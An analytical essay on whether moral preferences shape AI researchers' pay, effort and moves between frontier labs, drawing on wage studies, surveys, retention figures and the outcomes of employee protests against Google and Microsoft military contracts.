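Even this discount may not reflect moral preferences. In the first experiment, workers who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't. Burbano suggests that they expected such an employer to treat them fairly, which would appeal to a selfish person too. An AI researcher may likewise prefer a lab with a good ethical reputation because they expect it to be honest with them about their shares.

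On the scale of the hypothetical example, an 8% discount implies a moral term of 0.08, a 25% discount 0.29 and a 44% discount 0.58, all below the 0.69 needed for someone to accept half the pay. These are averages, and tastes vary a lot. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) also studied Swedish workers and found that they differ substantially in which firms they prefer, and that features other than pay account for much of the spread in wages, though the study didn't single out moral features. AI researchers probably don't all have moral terms close to the average either, and those with the highest may never have applied to a frontier lab.

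### Motivation and effort

Morals may also affect how hard people work. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak modelled this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses an effort level *e*, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus *b* for it. A worker who believes in the employer's mission also gets a personal benefit θ from success. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, so the worker's best choice is

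e = b + θ

The employer wants to maximise (b + θ)(π − b), its chance of success times what it keeps. The best bonus is therefore

b = (π − θ) / 2

as long as θ is smaller than π. If π is 0.8, a worker with no interest in the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker whose θ is 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer pays the believer half as much per success and gets 50% more successes.

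Suppose the employer takes on work that this person dislikes, and their θ falls to zero. If the bonus stays at 0.2, the success rate drops from 60% to 20%. Doubling the bonus would raise it only to 40%. A lab that signs an unpopular contract could therefore lose a lot of output even if nobody resigns. A colleague who thinks the contract is patriotic, however, might work harder than before.

This version assumes that the worker has no better offer. Well-known AI researchers usually have one and can ask their manager to match it, which limits how much a lab can save by hiring people who believe in its work. Outside offers should weaken the effect on effort less, because managers can't easily tell whether a researcher has run out of ideas or stopped caring.

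### What computer science students choose

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked six considerations, with 1 as the most important, and could add one of their own. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six, with an average rank of 5.01.

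A ranking doesn't show how much pay students would give up. Someone who ranks ethics last might still turn down a weapons maker if another company offered the same salary. But the students' applications suggest that ethics rarely ruled an employer out, since 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Abdalla and colleagues asked students about five concerns, including military work, invasion of privacy and harm to the environment. When a student reported a concern and had applied to a company involved in that activity, the survey displayed examples of the company's conduct. Of these students, 55% then said they were less likely to apply there. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% had already known something about the examples. The true effect is probably smaller than 55% suggests, because the students had just been shown the conflict between their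 concerns and their applications, and they did not have to act on their answers.

About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their plans said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns, and about as many said that such companies were impossible to avoid or offered some other moral defence. Some students argued that the company would hire someone else if they turned the job down. A few felt no conflict, and one said it would be "an honor to serve my country through my work".

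The students also thought their peers cared less than they did. Thirty percent were concerned or strongly concerned about military use of their work, but the students estimated that only 17% of people in their field were. On privacy, 22% reported strong concern, but only 1% thought strong concern was typical of the field. If staff at frontier labs make the same mistake, many who dislike a contract may keep quiet because they think their colleagues are happy with it.

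Most of the results come from 90 people, and the sample is too small and too dependent on volunteers to represent computer science students in general. The job market was also bad. Unemployment among young Canadians was 14.5%, and one respondent was ready to take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. This is consistent with the logarithm in the earlier example, since refusing an $80,000 job and living on $8,000 would require a moral term of 2.30, almost twice what it takes to leave $1 million for $300,000.

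An experienced AI researcher with three offers can refuse one without risking poverty. The students' answers may therefore understate how often experienced researchers act on their morals, although these researchers also have far more money to lose.

### Pay and shares at frontier labs

The largest known offers came in 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new superintelligence lab. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people received such offers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

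To refuse an offer of $62.5 million a year on moral grounds for a job that pays $1 million, a person would need a moral term of 4.1. People who refuse such offers often own shares in a fast-growing company, so they may be giving up much less than the reported amounts.

Few researchers get offers like Deitke's, but ordinary staff at the leading labs are also very well paid. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That average includes staff who aren't researchers, and a few very large awards probably push it well above what a typical employee gets.

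Shares give researchers a reason to stay at a lab because staff usually earn them over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave. Suppose a researcher has a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $4 million, which vest (become theirs) in equal parts over four years. If the company's value triples after one year, the remaining shares are worth $9 million, or $3 million for each year the researcher stays. The researcher would then need a moral term of 2.43 to leave for a $300,000 job, up from 1.54 before the company's value rose.

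If the researcher stays for all four years and the share price stays the same, they will own $12 million of shares. Until the company lists on the stock market, they may be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI arranged one in October 2025, in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Once the researcher can sell, the $12 million could provide $480,000 a year. If their pay at the lab has gone back to $1 million by then, the same move needs a moral term of only 0.64 (ignoring tax).

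Swedish data offer little support for the idea that wealth frees people to follow their morals. Krueger and colleagues found that the wealthiest fifth of workers were about 2.4 percentage points less likely than the poorest fifth to work in sustainable sectors, and the relationship disappeared when they followed the same people over time. But their wealth data cover ordinary Swedish workers over seven years, few of whom can have become multimillionaires in their thirties. The question could soon matter for many people at Anthropic, which filed for a listing in 2026, and a listing would be a better test. If savings do make it easier to act on moral objections, we should see more researchers resign over them, or move to lower-paid work they believe in, soon after they can sell their shares.

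## Do researchers move to labs with a better ethical reputation?

Far more researchers have moved to Anthropic, the frontier lab best known for its concern about safety, than have left it. Its reputation probably attracts some of them, but Anthropic has also been hiring extremely fast and paying employees partly in shares that have risen sharply in value. The published figures on job moves can't separate these causes, though they suggest that something besides fast hiring drew people from OpenAI.

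Moral preferences should matter most between labs that offer similar pay. In a simple example, researchers choose between two labs whose offers are equally attractive on average, but the difference between the offers varies from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale used earlier (roughly 30% of pay). If everyone would give up 8% of pay to work at the lab with the better ethical reputation, as Swedish workers did to work in sustainable sectors, about 60% would choose it. If they would give up 25%, about 83% would. Preferences too weak to make anyone leave for a university can therefore cause a very lopsided flow between labs.

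### How exit created a competitor

Anthropic owes much of its reputation to how it began. Seven people, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to found it. According to former employees cited in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of these former employees said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part. Money was probably a weaker motive, since Amodei recalled in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn) that the founders had no idea how the company would make any.

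Most of Anthropic's first recruits came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They had strong moral reasons to join, and joining was still a risk at the time.

The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic in 2021 gave those who stayed a new place to go. Before then, an OpenAI researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety could move to DeepMind or take a large pay cut outside the big labs. Afterwards, they could do similar work for former colleagues who shared their concern. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His move is one of the clearest cases of a researcher changing labs for moral reasons, because he stated his reason before he had a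 new employer who might influence what he said.

### SignalFire's figures

The most widely quoted evidence that Anthropic attracts and keeps staff comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analysed LinkedIn profiles. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier stayed for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1.

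The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*. Anthropic was tiny then, and many of its early recruits were committed members of the safety community, so the 80% retention rate is a poor guide to retention among the more than 5,000 people who work there now. The rate also includes employees who aren't researchers.

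The small number of employees is also a problem. If SignalFire tracked 200 early Anthropic employees, the standard error on the 80% retention rate would be nearly three points, so the two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be chance. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is less likely to be chance. A few months later, SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left the new labs out of its long-term retention rankings because they hadn't existed for long enough.

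People may also stay because leaving is difficult. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes reports that DeepMind barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while still paying them. OpenAI reportedly offered some staff bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra shares, to stop them joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Without such measures, the retention rates of 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI might have been lower.

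SignalFire has given two different explanations for Anthropic's lead. In May 2025 it credited researchers' autonomy, flexible work, career paths that don't require becoming a manager, and Claude's popularity among developers. It didn't mention safety as a reason. In July, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), which SignalFire wrote with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, called the company's mission the strongest factor. Neither explanation follows from the data, because LinkedIn profiles show where people went but not why.

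### Zeki's figures

Zeki Data's August 2026 count of 20,900 people is more useful here because it leaves out non-technical staff. The table gives the main results Nolan reported. The figures for hires per departure are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in these staff since 2022 | Share of DeepMind leavers who went there |
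|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 | Not reported | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 27% | – |

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left, but its position has since become much worse. Its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

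Hires per departure depend heavily on how fast a company is growing, so Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 doesn't prove that its staff are unusually loyal. For example, suppose 10% of staff quit every year at each of two labs, but one lab hires the equivalent of 20% of its staff and the other 160%. The first has two hires per departure and the second has 16, although their staff are equally likely to quit.

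Growth doesn't explain the whole gap. If the growth rates in the table also held in 2025, departures that year equalled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's. Some of the remaining difference is probably because more of Anthropic's staff had only just joined.

The ratios also vary a lot between sources. SignalFire's August 2025 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them. That is fairly close to Zeki's figure for Meta, but it differs from Zeki's figure for Anthropic by a factor of at least seven. SignalFire and Zeki used different job categories and periods, but the difference is too large to put much weight on the exact ratio.

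The destinations of people who leave DeepMind are harder to explain by moral preferences. In the 12 months to August 2026, Meta hired more of them than OpenAI did and nearly as many as Anthropic did. Yet the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 trusted Facebook (now Meta) much less than they trusted Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Meta's reputation may have improved since then, but its very large pay offers are a more obvious explanation.

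### How many moves to expect without any preference

SignalFire's ratios of 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 may also be misleading, because a larger lab has more people who could leave. If Lab A has 2,000 engineers and Lab B has 500, and 2% of the engineers at each lab move to the other every year, 40 people go from A to B and 10 go from B to A. The flow is 4 to 1 in favour of B, although engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch.

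Lab B can take in those 40 people only if it has enough openings, so hiring matters as well. If labs recruit from each other's staff at random, the number of moves from A to B is proportional to A's staff multiplied by B's hires. Moves in the other direction are proportional to B's staff multiplied by A's hires. Dividing one by the other gives

expected ratio = (B's hires ÷ B's staff) ÷ (A's hires ÷ A's staff)

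If both labs hire 200 people, B's hires equal 40% of its staff and A's equal 10%, which again gives 4 to 1.

We can use Zeki's growth rates as a rough substitute for hiring rates. Anthropic grew 152% a year and OpenAI 97%, so we should expect about 1.6 moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for every move the other way. We should expect about 5.6 moves from DeepMind to Anthropic for every move the other way.

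New recruits also rarely leave right away. At a lab growing 152% a year, about 60% of staff are in their first year, compared with 49% at OpenAI's growth rate and 21% at DeepMind's. If nobody leaves in their first year, the expected ratios rise further.

| | OpenAI to Anthropic | DeepMind to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from growth alone | 1.6 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Expected if nobody leaves in their first year | 2 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
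| SignalFire's figure | 8 to 1 | Nearly 11 to 1 |

The match for DeepMind is partly luck. The two companies' data cover different people and periods, and DeepMind also hires people to replace those who leave, which should lower the true expected ratio. SignalFire didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each lab. If it did, the pull towards Anthropic is stronger than the table suggests.

Even so, fast hiring could explain much of the flow from DeepMind but probably not most of the flow from OpenAI. A better reputation for safety could plausibly explain the rest, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety. But the founders could also recruit friends and former colleagues who were still there, and someone moving between two companies in San Francisco doesn't have to move house.

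Li and colleagues used a better method in their study of job changes up to 2022. They compared where people in AI jobs moved with where people in other jobs at firms in the same industry moved, which gave them a baseline for each flow. A study of labs could similarly compare researchers with, for example, accountants. If Anthropic attracted both equally strongly, its appeal would have little to do with anything specific to research. But accountants can have moral preferences too, so this result would be stronger evidence against freedom to publish as the explanation than against ethics.

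### Other reasons for moving

Pay in shares is probably the strongest rival explanation. In June 2026, Google lost four well-known researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. A Business Insider analysis relayed by 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才* (2026) argued that the simplest explanation was economic. Google pays staff largely in shares of a company already worth more than $4 trillion, which are unlikely to multiply in value. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might multiply in value after a stock-market listing.

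The analysis used the example of Noam Shazeer, who left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back through a licensing deal worth about $2.7 billion, from which he reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. About 20 months later, he left again for OpenAI. Within a day of his departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. If both men had cared most about ethical reputation, they would probably have chosen the same lab.

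The appeal of shares in a fast-growing private company explains moves out of Google better than moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, because OpenAI staff already had such shares. They might still have expected Anthropic, as the smaller company, to grow faster. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will help to test whether shares were the main attraction, because new recruits now get publicly traded shares, much as they would at Google. If Anthropic keeps hiring researchers from rivals at the same rate, the hope of a big gain at listing can't have been the main reason they joined.

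Limits on publishing may have pushed people out of DeepMind. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the rules made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed valuable techniques. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay from firms that let them publish, so AI researchers plausibly care about this too. But the ratio of hires to departures had been falling since 2023, and Meta's recruiting drive began soon after the new rules became public. Publication limits also don't explain much about why people chose Anthropic or OpenAI, which are trying just as hard to protect their own techniques.

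The same applies to pressure to work on products. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year, many of them to Gemini-related work. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind. Some researchers who wanted more freedom started companies instead of joining another lab. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers left to start Discovery Loop in August 2026.

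Access to computing power probably matters more for moves from universities and small startups than for moves out of DeepMind, since Google has a huge number of chips. Individual teams at DeepMind may still have too few if Gemini takes priority. Low morale is harder to assess because any of the other problems, including moral ones, can cause it. A researcher who tells a reporter that morale is bad may mean that Google is behind its competitors, that their friends have left, or that they hate the Pentagon contract.

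Past hiring can also lead to more hiring. Li and colleagues found that an American firm with ten times as many past AI hires as another gained about 11 times as many new ones. This effect is too small to explain Anthropic's lead, but it means that an early advantage, even one gained through reputation, can persist after the original reason for it has gone.

SignalFire suggested that staff like Anthropic for the autonomy it gives them, and this is becoming easier to test. SignalFire (2026) found that the frontier labs are increasingly staffed like big technology companies, with large sales, legal and finance departments. If autonomy was Anthropic's main attraction, its advantage should shrink as it becomes more bureaucratic.

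### What Amodei says about pay and mission

Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic keeps its staff because they believe in its mission. When Meta tried to hire them with enormous offers in 2025, he refused to match the offers. He told the *Big Technology Podcast* that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. He said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which he argued can't be bought. He also said that several employees had turned Meta down and that some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg.

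Meta still reportedly hired at least two Anthropic engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Neither had updated their public profiles when Jackson reported this, which shows how counts based on LinkedIn can miss recent departures. Altman made a similar claim to Amodei's, that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. If staff at both companies mostly refused, their refusals are weak evidence that Anthropic's ethics in particular kept its staff there.

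The people who stayed at Anthropic don't seem to have sacrificed much money either. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the company's November 2026 listing. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million each. These early and senior employees pull the average up, so most staff have less than $40 million. In 2025, nobody could be sure that the shares would do so well.

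According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is apparently meant to screen out recruits who come mainly for the money. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered honestly and said they wouldn't be happy.

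A question like this is reasonable but a weak filter. Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some senior engineers, and some candidates were reportedly paying more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. Anyone willing to pay for coaching can also learn to sound relaxed about losing their shares. If the screening does work, it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff might be unusually loyal to the mission because the company rejected everyone else, even if its reputation had no effect on who applied.

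Amodei also asks people who accept an offer to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. He says many of them came because of a responsible practice, and that rivals get tired of hearing about it and set up similar teams. If he is right, moral preferences can change how labs behave without permanently changing where researchers go, because the reason to move disappears once rivals copy the practice. But his account is the only evidence for this, and new hires whose boss has asked them to praise a responsible practice will probably do so whether or not it is why they joined.

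Researchers also disagree about which lab deserves the better reputation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". A researcher who mainly fears extinction might avoid Anthropic, while one who mainly objects to military work might admire it for refusing the Pentagon's terms. If these two effects cancelled out, a count of total moves would reveal neither.

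### How to find a moral effect

A sudden change in one lab's reputation would be the best opportunity to measure the effect. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, while OpenAI made a deal. One could compare where researchers moved before and after this, using a lab not involved in the dispute to account for other changes.

Suppose that before the dispute, 20% of people leaving OpenAI went to Anthropic, and afterwards 32% did. Among people leaving the uninvolved lab, the share rose from 20% to 28%. Anthropic's growing revenue and approaching listing might explain the eight-point rise shared by both groups. The extra four points among OpenAI leavers would then be an estimate of how many left for Anthropic because of OpenAI's deal. This would probably underestimate the whole moral effect, because people at the uninvolved lab might also have come to admire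 Anthropic more.

Chance is a bigger problem, because with 100 leavers from each lab in each period, the standard error on those four points would be nearly nine points. A convincing result would need well over a thousand leavers in each group, or a much larger effect. Some people also wait months after deciding to move, until their shares vest or a noncompete clause expires.

Applications would be better evidence than moves, since people can apply within days and far more people apply than move. The labs have this data, and they also know which candidates held offers from two labs at once and which offer each one accepted, so they could use Stern's method of comparing offers made to the same person.

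The closest public data are Anthropic's acceptance rates, which SignalFire put at 88% for technical jobs and 95% for sales and related jobs in July 2025. We can't tell from these whether Anthropic is unusually attractive without the same figures for other labs, but the higher rate for sales jobs suggests that its appeal isn't limited to researchers. Epoch AI's daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, listed in its *Leading AI companies*, shows how many jobs each company is trying to fill but not how many people want them. The archive could still help studies of researchers' moves correct for fast hiring.

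None of the figures in this section isolates the effect of the dispute. SignalFire's were published in 2025, and its 2026 report didn't update them for individual labs. Zeki's figure of 22 hires per departure at Anthropic also dates from 2025, so the dispute can't have caused it. AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention* reported that in March 2026 Amodei again credited the company's mission for keeping staff. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $19 billion, which would have made staff at any company keener to stay. Zeki's figures for DeepMind leavers cover roughly August 2025 to August 2026, with the dispute near the middle. Comparing those who left before and after the end of February would be an easy first test, if there were enough in each group.

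## What did staff protests against military contracts achieve from 2018 to 2025?

Protests achieved the most at Google in 2018, when the company let a Pentagon AI contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Later protests achieved much less. Microsoft went ahead with combat headsets for the US Army, Google dismissed dozens of people over protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, but probably more because of newspaper reporting than protests. Staff seem to have the most power when a project needs specialists who can refuse to do the work.

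### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts process the large volume of images from its drones. Google's software used machine learning to pick out and label objects such as buildings, and could track some of them to a limited extent, so analysts could identify possible targets faster. Google described the software as low-resolution object identification meant to save lives. The employees who objected believed it would help the military carry out drone strikes.

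Google joined Maven in September 2017 through another contractor, on terms that barred the Pentagon from naming the company without its approval. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, but a member of its defence sales team expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also linked Maven to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google's cloud division, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". After the news broke, the division's head, Diane Greene, told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

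Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in Project Maven in March 2018. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April, and Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put the total at over 4,000 by June, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter against the contract, according to The Intercept (2018).

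On 1 June, Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google kept working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019, so the petitioners did not get the cancellation they wanted.

Six days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people or directly help others injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights, and anything likely to cause overall harm. It said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

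This test was narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Maven itself would arguably have passed it, because the principal purpose of its software was to analyse images. Google also kept some ties to the project. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said another company would take over the work and run some of it on ordinary Google cloud servers.

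### What the protest changed

Greene provided the best evidence that the protest ended Google's Maven work. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report that she told staff Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Without the backlash, Google would very probably have sought more of this work, because its sales team expected the budget to grow fast. The backlash also included hostile press coverage and the academics' letter, so the staff protest was not the only cause, but leaks from inside Google provided material for much of that coverage.

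Google might well have published some AI principles without a protest. It said it had seen the need for them when it first considered the Maven contract, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that it had been forming policies on such questions for years. The weapons pledge is harder to explain without the protest, because in 2017 Google was pursuing military work more aggressively and would have had little apparent reason to publicly rule some of it out.

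In October 2018, Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. A recruitment plan for RAND's survey of software engineers attributed both this decision and the end of Google's work on Maven to the staff backlash. Google may instead have expected to lose to Amazon. But staff resistance may partly explain the missing certifications, since Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine influential engineers had refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature. In December 2022, Google won a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, so it stayed out of large Pentagon cloud contracts for about four years.

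### How Google dropped the weapons pledge

Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead its development in a global competition. The new principles don't rule out weapons, but they commit Google to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weighing benefits against risks.

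Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped the pledge weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Trump's return may have affected the timing, but by then Google already had a stake in the Pentagon's cloud business, and competitors such as OpenAI had begun to accept military work. The pledge was easy to withdraw because it was a company policy, not a contract with staff, and employees had no formal right to vote on the change or challenge it.

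The pledge had also done little to help staff who tried to use it. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI. Skaf, a Google employee, asked whether the contract complied with the AI principles. The contract went ahead, and according to her later legal complaint, quoted in Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026), Google responded to her question by informally flagging her.

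### Protests at Microsoft and over Project Nimbus

Microsoft won a $480 million contract in November 2018 to supply the US Army with a version of its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The Army wanted soldiers to train and fight with it, and listed "increased lethality" among its aims. In February 2019, a group of employees asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an external ethics board. More than 50 had signed the request at first, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft workers call for end to Pentagon contract*. A news report copied in Nexa's *Nadella* put the number at about 250, or roughly 0.2% of Microsoft's staff.

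Microsoft refused the demands in its employees' letter about the Army's HoloLens contract. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNN that the company had made "a principled decision" not to withhold technology from elected democratic governments, as MacSurfer relayed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had announced that position in a blog post four months before the letter, and had said that staff who objected to a project could move to another. The signatories replied that this option didn't help people who weren't told how Microsoft would use their work. Some engineers had developed HoloLens before the Army contract, expecting it to help architects and car designers.

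In 2021, the Army agreed to buy up to $21.9 billion of headsets. The programme then had setbacks because soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and the defence company Anduril took it over in 2025. The protest doesn't seem to have contributed to the setbacks or the takeover.

The campaign against Nimbus began in October 2021, when The Guardian published an anonymous letter that more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers had signed. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California for nearly ten hours. They wanted Google to cancel Nimbus, stop the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, and address what they called a mental health crisis that the contract had caused among staff.

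Google kept the contract after the sit-ins. It dismissed 28 people almost immediately (Alba and Love, 2024) and about 20 more the following week. National Review reports at least nine arrests and gives the organisers' count of about 50 dismissals, which Google declined to confirm. In a memo quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024), Google's head of security wrote that protesters had taken over offices, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins.

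American labour law may give moral protests little protection. Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a protest at its headquarters in 2024 over the war in Gaza and the company's business with Israel. In July 2026, lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, concluded that the dismissals were lawful (Redmond, 2026). They argued that a protest is protected only if one of its aims is to improve employees' own conditions at work (Labor Relations Update, 2026). The dismissed workers had argued that ties to Israel might hurt Microsoft's finances and therefore their pay, but the lawyers found this connection too remote.

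If the board's lawyers are right, employees who protest about their pay have more legal protection than those who protest that their work might contribute to deaths. A lawyer quoted by McCarter said that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. The Nimbus protesters did make demands about harassment and mental health, but occupying an office creates legal problems of its own. In July 2026, a federal judge allowed part of Skaf's retaliation lawsuit against Google to proceed.

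### Microsoft's 2025 restriction

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service) demanded that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. The organisers said that well over 1,000 employees had signed their petition. In 2025, Microsoft dismissed several more people who had interrupted company events or occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In May that year, it also announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people.

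On 6 August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of a huge number of phone calls made by Palestinians. Microsoft ordered a new review. Seven weeks after the report, Microsoft president Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and thanked The Guardian for its reporting.

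The timing suggests the news story was the main cause, because more than a year of protest had not produced this result. But the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, and the protesters had made it harder for managers to ignore the story. Employees who quietly gave information to reporters may have achieved more than those who occupied an office.

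The restriction fell far short of what the protesters wanted. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Outsiders can't easily check whether the restriction has held.

| Protest | Main demand | Staff involved | Company's response | Did any gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract expire and made the weapons pledge | Pledge lasted until February 2025 |
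| Army headsets, Microsoft, 2019 | Cancel the contract and stop weapons work | About 250 signatures | Refused | No gain |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2021–24 | Cancel the contract | Over 90 signatures in 2021, dozens at the 2024 protests | Dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count | No gain |
| Israeli military contracts, Microsoft, 2024–25 | End all of them | Over 1,000 signatures, by the organisers' count | Dismissed protesters, later cut some services to one unit | Unclear |

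### Do scarce skills give staff bargaining power?

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, attributed the early successes to staff's bargaining power. Belfield argued that staff have this power when they can harm an employer that refuses their demands and can withstand the dispute themselves. AI specialists were hard to replace and could easily find other well-paid jobs. Large technology companies also depend on consumers' goodwill, so bad publicity hurts them. Belfield saw the lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements as weaknesses in the staff's position.

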